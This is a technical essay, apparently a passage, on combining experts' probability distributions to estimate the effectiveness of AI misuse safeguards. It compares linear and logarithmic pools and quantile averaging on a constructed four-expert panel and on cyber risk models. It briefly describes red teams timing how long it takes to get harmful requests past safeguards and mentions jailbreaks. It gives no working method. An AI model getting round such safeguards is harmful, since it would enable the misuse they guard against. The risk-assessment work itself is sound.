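# Combining disagreeing expert distributions when estimating how well AI safeguards work

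## What experts are asked about a safeguard and why their answers must be combined

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system, such as a classifier that blocks requests for help with a weapon, or a rule about who may use a powerful model. Developers and regulators who choose among safeguards want to know how much catastrophic risk each one removes, and they rely heavily on experts to estimate this. In expert elicitation, as O’Hagan (2019) describes it in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, an analyst questions an expert about an uncertain quantity and expresses the expert's knowledge as a probability distribution. Experts on AI risk often give distributions that lie a factor of ten or a hundred apart. Getting a single estimate from them requires a rule for combining their answers, and different rules can give very different estimates.

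The baseline risk is the annual probability of the catastrophe without the safeguard. Effectiveness is the fraction of the baseline risk that the safeguard removes. Multiplying the two gives the risk removed, and the rest is the residual risk. With a baseline risk of 1% a year and an effectiveness of 80%, the safeguard removes 0.8 percentage points and leaves a residual risk of 0.2% a year.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, put questions of this kind to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They asked how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study. It rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise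 influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

In the memo, "baseline" refers only to the 0.3%. Here, the baseline risk is the 1.25% risk without the safeguards. The package removes 0.85 points of that risk, an effectiveness of 68%. Measured against only the 0.95 points that AI added, the same package is 89% effective, so an effectiveness figure means little without knowing which risk it is a fraction of. The 68% is also rough because the expert who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the next.

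### Why test results are not enough

An actuary can check a model of flood risk against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that AI risk modellers have no such check. The catastrophes have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the model. A panel on cyberattacks can at least use decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) observes that a panel on biological attacks has to reason about attacks that have never occurred.

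Developers do test safeguards, and Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how far such tests reach. In their scheme a developer hires a red team, people paid to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how long each member needs to get a given number of requests answered. The result is a measure of effort. To turn effort into risk, the authors write the expected damage per year as

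$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ the damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ the chance that an attempt succeeds after the attacker has put in time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ the distribution of how long attackers are willing to persist. A safeguard enters through $p$. An attacker who needs $r$ answers, and could get $Q$ of them per day from an unguarded model, used to spend $r/Q$ days; now the same progress costs $r/Q + E(r)$ days, where $E(r)$ is the extra time spent on evasion. Some attackers give up before they get that far, and the integral shrinks.

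The red team measures $E(r)$. Surveyed experts estimate nearly everything else, using tests of the unguarded model to help them estimate $Q$ and how much the model raises the chance of success. The risk model keeps $a$ and $D$ the same with and without the safeguard, so both cancel when the risk with the safeguard is divided by the risk without it. The only expert views that affect effectiveness are therefore those about persistence and success. But $a$ and $D$ don't cancel in the risk removed, so if one expert expects ten attempts a year and another a thousand, their estimates of it differ a hundredfold on identical test results. Clymer and colleagues call the risk model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

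Scores on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, leave a similar gap. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat such scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output, because harm also depends on who attacks, whom they attack and how. They recommend asking specialists about events with little data, such as a safeguard failing. Jackson and colleagues are warier of elicitation, which they describe as partly "a compensatory mechanism for shortcomings in evaluation design". They warn that relying heavily on it shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgement.

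### From three percentiles to a distribution

Experts usually give only a few points on a probability distribution, commonly the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert whose 95th percentile for a risk is 2% thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is higher. At the 50th percentile, or median, the expert thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, who work on cyberattacks, get their points from four questions. They ask each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the expert is, between 50% and 100%, that the range contains the true value. If the quantity is a probability, they then fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves limited to values between zero and one.

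When an estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, risk analysts often use the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The distribution is determined by its median $m$ and its error factor $k$, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. The 5th percentile must then be $m/k$, so analysts can ask the expert for a third percentile to check whether the lognormal shape fits the expert's beliefs. The bell curve has standard deviation $\sigma = \ln k / 1.645$, and the mean of the quantity is $m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$.

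The exponential in the last formula makes the mean rise quickly as the error factor grows. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA guide by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, compares error factors of 3 and 9 for a component with a median failure rate of 50 per million hours. The first two rows below give the guide's percentiles and means; the last row and the last column follow from the same formulas.

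| Expert's distribution | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean | Chance of exceeding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error factor 3 | 16.7 | 50 | 150 | 62.5 | 15% |
| Error factor 9 | 5.6 | 50 | 450 | 122 | 30% |
| 5.6 and 450 are really the 25th and 75th percentiles | 0.2 | 50 | about 10,600 | about 10,100 | 42% |

With an error factor of 9, the mean is almost two and a half times the median, and about three quarters of the probability lies below the mean. The mean depends on the size of each value as well as its probability, so a small chance of a very high rate raises it without changing the median.

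The last row is included because experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Britton and colleagues say that people asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles are likely to give values closer to the 25th and 75th, especially for rare events. Fully correcting for this would multiply the mean by more than eighty without changing the median. Unlike a failure rate, an annual probability cannot exceed one, so the effect on a catastrophe estimate would be smaller, but in the same direction. In both cases, the mean depends most on the part of the distribution that experts know least about.

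This kind of skew can be hard to see in an estimate of effectiveness. Suppose an expert gives a median of 90%, with a range from 50% to 99%. The share of risk left over then has a median of 10% and ranges from 1% to 50%. The residual risk therefore has a fiftyfold spread, even though the effectiveness estimate looks only moderately uncertain.

Lewis (1985) described another drawback of medians in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*. Analysts can add the mean probabilities of separate accident sequences to get the overall probability of, say, a reactor meltdown, but they cannot do this with medians. An analyst who wants the total risk from several routes to a catastrophe therefore needs each expert's mean, which depends on the upper tail of the expert's distribution.

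### Uncertainty within and between experts

A wide range of answers can have several causes, including chance. Even if everybody knew that the risk was exactly 1% a year, nobody could say whether the catastrophe would come next year. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US nuclear regulator, separates this randomness from gaps in knowledge, which may concern the value of a parameter, the form of the model, or scenarios the model leaves out.

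The percentiles that Murray and colleagues collect show how unsure experts are about the average success rate of an attack step or the average damage, not how much individual attacks vary around those averages. Murray and colleagues accept that leaving out this variation probably understates the total risk where a few attacks do most of the harm, and they would model such extremes separately. Their companion paper on cyber risk, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), adds that people find it hard to judge the likelihood and size of extreme events by intuition.

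Once an analyst has merged experts' answers into one curve, a reader cannot tell from it whether the experts disagreed or were each unsure. Suppose two experts are each sure of their answer to within a factor of three, but one centres on 0.01% a year and the other on 1%. Another two both centre on 0.1% and say it could be ten times higher or lower. Merging each pair's answers may produce curves that cover a similar range. But at least one expert in the first pair is badly wrong, and the two could probably find out why they disagree, perhaps because they assume different numbers of groups would attempt an attack. The experts in the second pair agree with each other, but neither knows much about the answer.

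Touzet and colleagues reproduce the engineer Paté-Cornell's levels of risk analysis. At the fourth level, the analyst presents a single curve that combines all the uncertainties. At the fifth, the analyst presents a family of curves, and the distance between them can show how far the experts differ.

### What a decision needs

Two figures matter in deciding on a safeguard. One is the expected loss averted, which is the mean risk removed multiplied by the loss the catastrophe would cause. If the mean risk removed is 0.8 percentage points a year and the loss would be $100 billion, the safeguard averts an expected $800 million a year, which can be compared with its cost. To find the mean risk removed, the analyst should multiply baseline risk by effectiveness within each expert's distribution, then average the results. An expert who fears very capable attackers may well expect both a high baseline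 risk and a weak safeguard, and multiplying average baseline risk by average effectiveness would then overstate the risk removed.

The other figure is the chance that the residual risk exceeds a limit. American guidance on environmental risk assessment, *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), illustrates this with an assessor who is 95 percent confident that the risk is below the level of concern and therefore needs no further analysis. Murray and colleagues want AI risk models to support similar statements, such as a given probability that annual cyber damages will exceed a given sum. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes triggers tied to percentiles.

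The tail affects these figures to very different degrees. In the table, with 100 as the limit, the chance of exceeding it rises from 15% to 30% to 42%, while the mean rises from 62.5 to 122 to about 10,100. Two ways of combining experts' distributions could therefore give similar chances of exceeding a limit but very different estimates of what a safeguard is worth.

If each expert's distribution would lead to the same decision on its own, there is no need to combine them. Otherwise the decision-maker weighs the experts somehow, with or without a stated rule. Picking the most persuasive expert, for example, gives the others a weight of zero. The established methods fall into a few families. Mathematical pooling turns several distributions into one with a formula, for instance by averaging the experts' probabilities or their values at each percentile. Performance weighting gives more weight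 to experts who did well on seed questions, which are questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Structured discussion lets the experts compare reasons and revise their distributions, so that less disagreement remains to be averaged. Separate reporting keeps the distributions apart and shows the decision-maker what follows from each.

### AI risk modelling in 2026

The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers to model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those methods are. They compare two main proposals. The SaferAI approach breaks an attack scenario into steps and has experts put a number on each step. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability attached to each link, to estimate whether a threat has crossed a limit. Both need expert judgement for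 their inputs.

That judgement takes a lot of expert time. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert to complete one risk model. Barrett and colleagues used human experts for the AI estimates in only one of their cyber models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. They simulated the panels for the other models with large language models.

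Workshop participants considered three sources of estimates. Specialists in the field offer the most valid ones, but few of them also understand AI development well enough. Generalist forecasters with good records may do about as well on some questions, though participants doubted that this would hold for highly technical ones. Language models are cheap and quick, and some of their estimates track human ones closely, but nobody has shown that their estimates of AI risk are accurate in absolute terms. They also share an architecture with the systems being assessed, so using them is partly circular. Human panels don't provide a firm standard for checking the models' estimates, because different groups of experts reach different estimates themselves.

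Jackson and colleagues expect the field to maintain several risk models in parallel. Their research priorities for the field include how to combine the models' outputs and how to communicate disagreement between them. They think agreement on rank may matter more for decisions than accuracy, since two models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same intervention higher. Agreement on rank is enough for someone with a fixed budget choosing from a list of safeguards. It is not enough to decide whether the best safeguard is worth its price or whether the residual risk is under the limit, because those decisions depend on the size of the estimates.

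## A constructed panel of four experts under three pooling rules

The four experts in this section are invented, and their numbers are simple enough to check by hand. They disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and how well the safeguard works. Expert A puts the median baseline risk at 0.001% a year, B at 0.01%, C at 0.1% and D at 1%. The experts with higher risk estimates give lower estimates of the safeguard's effectiveness, which are 90% for A, 80% for B, 50% for C and 20% for D.

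Each expert's distribution for the baseline risk is lognormal with an error factor of 10, meaning that the 95th percentile is ten times the median. The natural log of the risk then has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.40, and the mean risk is 2.66 times the median. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert is certain about effectiveness. Each expert's risk removed and residual risk are therefore the baseline risk multiplied by fixed numbers, so they are also lognormal with an error factor of 10. All risks in the table are annual.

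| Expert | Median baseline risk | Effectiveness | Median risk removed | Mean risk removed | Median residual risk | 95th percentile of residual risk | Chance that residual risk exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001% | 90% | 0.0009% | 0.0024% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | about 1 in 40 billion |
| B | 0.01% | 80% | 0.008% | 0.021% | 0.002% | 0.02% | about 1 in 220,000 |
| C | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.13% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
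| D | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.53% | 0.8% | 8% | 44% |

D's curve puts a 0.05% probability on baseline risks above 100%, which are impossible. Capping those values at 100% would lower D's mean by only about 1%, so the calculations below use the uncapped curve.

### The three formulas

Let $f_i$ be expert $i$'s probability density and $w_i$ the expert's weight, with the weights adding to one. Here every weight is a quarter. The linear pool averages the densities:

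$$f_{\text{lin}}(x)=\sum_i w_i f_i(x)$$

The pooled probability of any range of values is the same weighted average of the experts' probabilities for that range. Drawing a value from the linear pool is equivalent to picking an expert at random, with chances equal to the weights, and then drawing a value from that expert's distribution.

The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the product so that it totals one:

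$$f_{\text{log}}(x)=\frac{\prod_i f_i(x)^{w_i}}{\int \prod_i f_i(u)^{w_i}\,du}$$

For a single yes-or-no event, this amounts to taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds.

Quantile averaging works on values instead of probabilities. If $Q_i(p)$ is the value that expert $i$ thinks the quantity will stay below with probability $p$, then

$$Q_{\text{avg}}(p)=\sum_i w_i Q_i(p)$$

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, contrasts the linear pool with quantile averaging geometrically. Each expert's cumulative curve has values on the horizontal axis and probabilities on the vertical axis. The linear pool averages the curves' heights at each value, while quantile averaging averages their horizontal positions at each height.

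For this panel, logarithmic pooling and quantile averaging both give a lognormal distribution with the same error factor as the experts' distributions. Its median is the geometric mean of the experts' medians under logarithmic pooling and their arithmetic mean under quantile averaging. On a logarithmic scale, the experts' distributions are bell curves of equal width, and their logarithmic pool is another bell curve of that width, centred on the average of their centres. Quantile averaging keeps the lognormal shape because the experts' distributions differ only in scale, a case that *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) treats in general. For the beta distributions that SaferAI fits to probabilities, *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2018) shows that the logarithmic pool is also a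 beta distribution, with parameters that are weighted averages of the experts' parameters.

The linear pool of the panel is a mixture of four lognormal distributions, so its percentiles have to be found numerically.

| Annual figure | Linear pool | Quantile averaging | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed: median | 0.019% | 0.065% | 0.016% |
| Risk removed: mean | 0.172% | 0.172% | 0.044% |
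| Risk removed: 95th percentile | 0.75% | 0.65% | 0.16% |
| Residual risk: 5th percentile | 0.00003% | 0.021% | 0.0009% |
| Residual risk: median | 0.010% | 0.21% | 0.009% |
| Residual risk: mean | 0.57% | 0.57% | 0.025% |
| Residual risk: 95th percentile | 2.6% | 2.1% | 0.09% |
| Chance that residual risk exceeds 1% | 11% | 13% | 0.04% |

The mean risk removed, which determines what the safeguard is worth, differs fourfold between the linear and logarithmic pools. The chance that the residual risk exceeds 1% a year differs by a factor of about 260. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that the residual risk was below 1% a year would approve the safeguard under the logarithmic pool and refuse it under either of the other two rules. But the linear and logarithmic pools have almost the same median residual risk, so a summary that gave only medians would hide these differences.

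Expert D accounts for 77% of the mean risk removed under the linear pool, despite expecting the safeguard to work least well. D's baseline risk is so high that removing a fifth of it reduces risk by more than removing 90% of A's very small baseline, as A expects.

### Why the tails differ

Under the linear pool, the chance that a quantity $X$ exceeds a limit $t$ is the weighted average of the experts' own chances, none of which can be negative. For every expert $i$, therefore,

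$$P_{\text{lin}}(X>t)\;\ge\;w_i\,P_i(X>t)$$

D gives a 44% chance that the residual risk exceeds 1% and has a weight of a quarter, so the pooled chance cannot fall below 10.9%, however low the other three experts' estimates are. The pooled chance is 11.3%, and C contributes almost all of the other 0.4 points.

The logarithmic pool has no such floor. If one expert with a positive weight gives a value zero density, the pooled density there is also zero, whatever the other experts think. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) note this difference in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, a study of steel flows. They regard the linear pool as the more conservative choice because it keeps any value that at least one expert finds plausible.

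No expert on the constructed panel gives a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has much the same effect on the logarithmic pool. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) consider one expert who gives an event a 0.1% chance and another who gives it 50%. The logarithmic pool is about 3%, and the linear pool is about 25%.

The upper tail of the logarithmic pool depends heavily on the most optimistic expert, A, while that of the linear pool depends heavily on the most pessimistic, D. Removing A raises the logarithmic pool's probability of a residual risk above 1% from 0.04% to 1.2%, but raises the linear pool's only from 11% to 15%. Removing D lowers the linear pool's probability from 11% to 0.5%.

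Neyman and Roughgarden defend the logarithmic pool's behaviour for experts who are calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. A calibrated expert who says 0.1% must have strong evidence against the event, whereas one who says 50% may have no evidence either way, so it is sensible to lean towards the first. That defence is hard to apply to A. Nobody can check A's calibration on AI catastrophes, and A gave only a median and a 95th percentile. The odds of one in 40 billion follow from the analyst's choice of a lognormal curve. The logarithmic pool is sensitive to that choice far out in the tail. The choice hardly affects the linear pool, since raising A's chance to one in a thousand would add only 0.025 percentage points.

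Another way to choose between the rules is to ask which errors matter. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, pair each pool with a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a forecaster according to the outcome. They imagine an aggregator who earns such a score and pays each expert under the same rule, in proportion to the expert's weight. The linear pool maximises the aggregator's worst-case profit under the quadratic score, and the logarithmic pool does so under the logarithmic score. Changing a forecast from 1% to 0.1% can change the logarithmic score a lot but barely changes the quadratic score. Expected losses depend on absolute differences in probability, which is a reason to prefer the linear pool when calculating them. Ratios matter more when the aim is to tell a one-in-a-thousand event from a one-in-a-million event.

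### Merging outcomes

Neyman and Roughgarden's 2022 paper also has an example with three outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are that attackers jailbreak the model, that they steal it, and that the safeguard holds. One expert gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and the other gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The logarithmic pool gives about 2.7% to each kind of failure and 94.6% to the safeguard holding.

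If the two kinds of failure are merged, so that the only question is whether the safeguard holds, both experts put the chance at 49.98%, and the logarithmic pool gives the same figure. The pooled chance has fallen from 94.6% to about half because the questionnaire has one fewer category, even though the experts' beliefs haven't changed. The linear pool gives 49.98% in both cases.

The higher figure is reasonable if one expert has strong evidence against a jailbreak and the other has strong evidence against theft, because someone who had both pieces of evidence would expect the safeguard to hold. Neyman and Roughgarden use the example to support the logarithmic pool. But the same percentages could come from two experts who each overlooked a route of attack, and then 94.6% would be dangerously high.

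Consistency under merging follows from a stronger condition that Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call eventwise independence. It requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the probabilities that the experts give to that event. Dietrich and List combine it with unanimity preservation, which requires the pool to match the experts whenever they all hold the same distribution. Aczél and Wagner, and McConway, proved in the early 1980s that with more than two possible outcomes only linear pools satisfy both conditions. McConway also showed that eventwise independence is equivalent to requiring that an event's pooled probability stay the same when the analyst adds other events to the questionnaire or removes them.

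The drawback is that each expert must have the same weight for every event. Suppose a biologist assigns a 70% probability to the next serious AI incident involving biology, 10% to a cyberattack and 20% to something else, while a security specialist assigns 10%, 70% and 20%. Letting each expert set the probability for their own field would give biology and cyberattack 70% each, which adds up to 140% even though the two outcomes exclude each other.

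### Adding new evidence

The logarithmic pool has an advantage when evidence arrives after the elicitation. Suppose two experts give chances of 10% and 50% that a safeguard has a serious flaw. A test then gives a result nine times as likely if the flaw exists as if it does not. Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's odds by nine, which raises the first expert's chance from 10% to 50% and the second's from 50% to 90%.

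| Order of work | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Update each expert, then pool | 70% | 75% |
| Pool the experts, then update | 79% | 75% |

The technical name for this agreement between the two orders is external Bayesianity. It follows from a short calculation. Let $L(x)$ be the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the true value is $x$. Updating each expert multiplies each density by $L(x)$, apart from a constant, and logarithmic pooling then gives a density proportional to

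$$\prod_i \left(f_i(x)L(x)\right)^{w_i}=L(x)\prod_i f_i(x)^{w_i}$$

because the weights add to one. The right-hand side is also what an analyst gets by pooling first and updating afterwards.

Dietrich and List argue that a rule without this property invites manipulation. With the linear pool, a developer who knew the test result could choose between a panel estimate of 70% and one of 79% by releasing the result before or after the pooling. The two estimates differ because updating a linear pool by Bayes' rule also changes the weights, giving more to experts who had thought the evidence likely. The expert who started at 50% thought a bad test result more likely than the other did, so that expert's weight rises from a half to about 74%. Updating the experts separately and then weighting them equally ignores how likely each had thought the result was.

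Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) gives a version in which the pooled density at a value must also depend, apart from rescaling, only on the experts' densities at that value. Dietrich and List find such results less persuasive, because other externally Bayesian rules exist, with weights that vary with the experts' opinions, and the additional assumptions that exclude them are technical and not compelling in themselves.

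No reasonable rule combines the main advantage of each pool. With more than two outcomes, only linear pools satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation, and a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if one expert has all the weight. In another paper, Genest similarly found that two appealing axioms of group rationality together produce a consensus that ignores all but one expert.

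The linear pool links baseline risk and effectiveness even if every expert considers them unrelated. In the constructed panel, learning that the baseline risk was about 1% would make D's view the most credible, and with it an effectiveness of 20%. Because of this link, multiplying the pooled mean baseline risk by the average effectiveness would give 0.44% removed instead of 0.172%, so it matters whether analysts combine parameters before or after running a model. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* proves that the logarithmic pool keeps two quantities independent if each expert's joint density treats them as independent. But this does not extend to every pair of events. Dietrich and List report that linear and logarithmic pools both sometimes create dependence between events that all the experts consider independent, unless one expert has all the weight. They doubt that this is always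 a fault, since some of the independence in experts' beliefs is accidental and reflects no insight into causes.

Even unanimity preservation is open to question. Suppose two experts both started from a chance of 1% and each reached 10% on separate evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 11, so someone with both pieces would multiply them by 121 and reach about 55%, but both the linear and the logarithmic pool give 10%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them when experts hold entirely private information, with an adjustment for the information they share. They reserve the logarithmic pool for experts who have the same information and interpret it differently. A real panel on AI safeguards would usually fall between these two cases, since its members read many of the same evaluations but have worked on different systems.

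### When risk removed and residual risk do not add up

For each expert, risk removed plus residual risk equals baseline risk. This also holds for the means of the linear pool, where 0.172% removed plus 0.568% residual equals the pooled mean baseline risk of 0.740%. Quantile averaging preserves the identity too, and in this panel it does so at every percentile.

The logarithmic pool does not. Applied to each quantity separately, it gives these means:

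| Quantity pooled | Mean under the logarithmic pool |
|---|---|
| Risk removed | 0.044% |
| Residual risk | 0.025% |
| Sum of the two | 0.069% |
| Baseline risk | 0.084% |

The pooled risk removed is 52% of the pooled baseline risk, the geometric mean of 90%, 80%, 50% and 20%. The pooled residual risk is 30% of the pooled baseline risk, the geometric mean of 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%. Together they add up to 82%, so about 18% of the baseline risk is missing. An analyst could therefore report an effectiveness of 52% from the risk removed, or 70% from the residual risk. In this panel, the two figures would agree only if all the experts gave the same effectiveness.

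The problem arises because pooling residual risk and risk removed separately discards the relation between them. That relation depends on effectiveness, about which the experts disagree, so nobody can work out the residual risk from the risk removed alone. A change of units does not cause the problem. A derivation in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, shows that the logarithmic pool gives equivalent results before and after any one-to-one change of variable, so an analyst can pool risks, their logarithms or their reciprocals and get the same answer.

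The natural repair is to pool each expert's joint distribution for baseline risk and effectiveness and calculate both results from that single pool, but the veto makes this impossible for this panel. A gives zero probability to any effectiveness other than 90%, and B to any other than 80%, so every combination is ruled out by at least one expert and the pool has no probability left to rescale. If the experts gave overlapping ranges for effectiveness, the joint pool would exist and its removed and residual risk would add up. It would still give very little probability to any combination that one expert considered nearly impossible.

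### Whether a pool has to obey these rules

Much of the case for these axioms assumes that the pooled distribution should behave like a rational person's beliefs, but one can object that it is nobody's belief. Stewart and Ojea Quintana note in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* that pooling can produce an opinion that no member of the group endorses. None of the four constructed experts thinks the safeguard removes 52% of the risk. On one interpretation, a pool is only a rough summary of several opinions, and there is no obvious reason why a summary should change with new evidence the way a person's beliefs should.

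Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept that the properties a pool needs depend on its use, but they explain why a group might want its decisions to follow from a coherent set of probabilities. A group that breaks the rules of updating can accept a series of bets that each look fair at the time but together guarantee a loss. Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise, which members adopt only when acting for the group, from a consensus, which members are supposed to adopt as their own opinion.

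For safeguards, how much each axiom matters depends on what the analyst plans to do with the estimate. External Bayesianity matters little to a regulator who publishes one estimate and does not revise it, but more to a developer who revises its estimate after every round of testing. The adding-up axiom is harder to give up in either case, because a report contradicts itself if its removed and residual risks don't sum to its baseline.

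A more demanding standard is to treat each expert's answer as evidence and update on it, allowing for how reliable the experts are and how much information they share. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart find conditions under which this gives the same result as the logarithmic pool, but they describe the conditions as restrictive. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prefer to keep the whole set of weighted averages of the experts' distributions instead of a single distribution. They update every member of the set and show that the order of pooling and updating then makes no difference. For the constructed panel, the probability that residual risk exceeds 1% a year ranges from almost zero to 44% across the set. This range reflects the experts' disagreement, but it does not answer the regulator's question about 95% confidence.

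### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Quantile averaging attracts analysts partly because they can average the experts' 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles directly, without fitting curves first. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) argued that it is a serious rival to the linear pool. They showed that the two methods always have the same mean and that the quantile average has the lower variance, and they supported their case with forecasts of inflation and economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The debate since then has been over whether the lower variance reflects precision or overconfidence.

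Cooke (2022) explains the difference in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*. The variance of an equally weighted linear pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so it increases as their means move further apart. The variance of the quantile average is at most the average of the experts' variances, and shifting one expert's whole distribution up or down doesn't change it. For residual risk in the constructed panel, the standard deviation is 2.8 percentage points under the linear pool and 1.4 under quantile averaging.

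The effect is larger in ratio terms. Each expert's 95th percentile is 100 times their 5th. The same is true of the quantile average, even though the experts' medians for residual risk are up to 8,000 times apart. The linear pool's 95th percentile is more than 80,000 times its 5th. The quantile average gives a 95% probability that the residual risk is above 0.021%, while two of the four experts, A and B, each give a probability of more than 95% that it is below.

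Defenders of quantile averaging reply that the linear pool is too wide. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is underconfident, by an amount proportional to how much the forecasts disagree. Disagreement widens the pool, which implies a larger error, but averaging different forecasts makes the error smaller. The paper also gives conditions under which quantile averaging is more confident than the linear pool without being overconfident, although the quantile average is not perfectly calibrated either. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) calibrates each weather model against past errors, then averages the quantiles so that differences between models don't inflate a spread that is already about right. *Forecast combinations* cites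 Busetti's finding that quantile averaging did better than both the linear and the logarithmic pool when the individual forecasts had large biases.

Experts' own ranges are seldom that well calibrated. Cooke tested the methods on 49 elicitations since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. At the 5% level, a statistical test of calibration rejected about three quarters of the individual experts. It rejected the quantile average in 28 of the 49 studies and the equally weighted linear pool in two. Even at the 0.1% level, where rejection requires much stronger evidence, it rejected the quantile average in 15 studies and the linear pool in one. The quantile averages were about twice as informative as the linear pools on Cooke's measure, which rewards narrow distributions, but they often missed the true values.

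Cooke also compared point estimates. The average of the experts' medians had a mean relative error of 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for the median of the linear pool. A few very large errors dominate those means, and the geometric means were much closer, at 0.63 and 0.43. Cooke invented a competing method based on performance weights and so has an interest in the dispute, but this comparison uses equal weights and doesn't depend on that method.

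The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Quantile averaging suits forecasts whose widths are already right, and the linear pool's extra width compensates for overconfident experts. A panel like the constructed one looks more like the second case. If its 90% ranges for the baseline risk were well calibrated, about 3.6 of the four would be expected to contain the true value, but apart from values exactly on a boundary, no value lies inside more than two. One question cannot establish that the experts are badly calibrated in general, but this much disagreement is a poor basis for a pooled range as narrow as each of theirs. Cooke recommends quantile averaging for a different task, interpolating between distributions for different conditions. If experts have estimated how far a pollutant spreads at 10 and 20 kilometres from its source, averaging the quantiles gives a reasonable distribution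 for 15 kilometres, while a linear pool can be wider than the distribution at 20.

The result of quantile averaging also depends on the scale used, especially when experts differ by orders of magnitude. The figures above come from averaging percentiles of the risk itself. Averaging percentiles of the logarithm of the risk and then converting back is the same as taking geometric means, and for this panel it gives exactly the logarithmic pool. The mean risk removed would fall from 0.172% to 0.044% a year, and the chance of a residual risk above 1% would fall from 13% to 0.04%.

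## Linear pools in two cyber risk models

Two published models of cyberattack risk use the linear pool, but at different points in the calculation. SaferAI's December 2025 ransomware model calculates a total for each expert, then pools the totals. A July 2026 model of software exploits first pools experts' views of a security control, then reduces the pool to a single number before calculating any risk. The order also matters for AI safeguards, because the risk removed is a product of two quantities that the same experts may estimate.

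### Nine experts on ransomware

The ransomware model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* concerns criminal groups of about ten people. They break into small and medium-sized firms through public-facing web applications, copy and encrypt the data, and demand a ransom. The expected damage per year is

$$R = N \times A \times D \times \prod_j p_j$$

where $N$ is the number of such groups, $A$ the attempts each makes in a year, $D$ the average damage from a successful attack, and $p_j$ the chance that attackers who have completed the earlier steps also complete step $j$. SaferAI assumes that the attackers have full access to an AI system's capabilities, with no effective safeguard in their way. $R$ is therefore a baseline risk expressed in dollars, although SaferAI itself uses "baseline" for the risk without AI.

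SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They estimated the ten factors for AI systems at five levels of capability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task that the system could reliably solve. Each expert therefore gave about 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds, with a discussion in between. Each set consisted of a best guess, a plausible range and the expert's confidence in that range.

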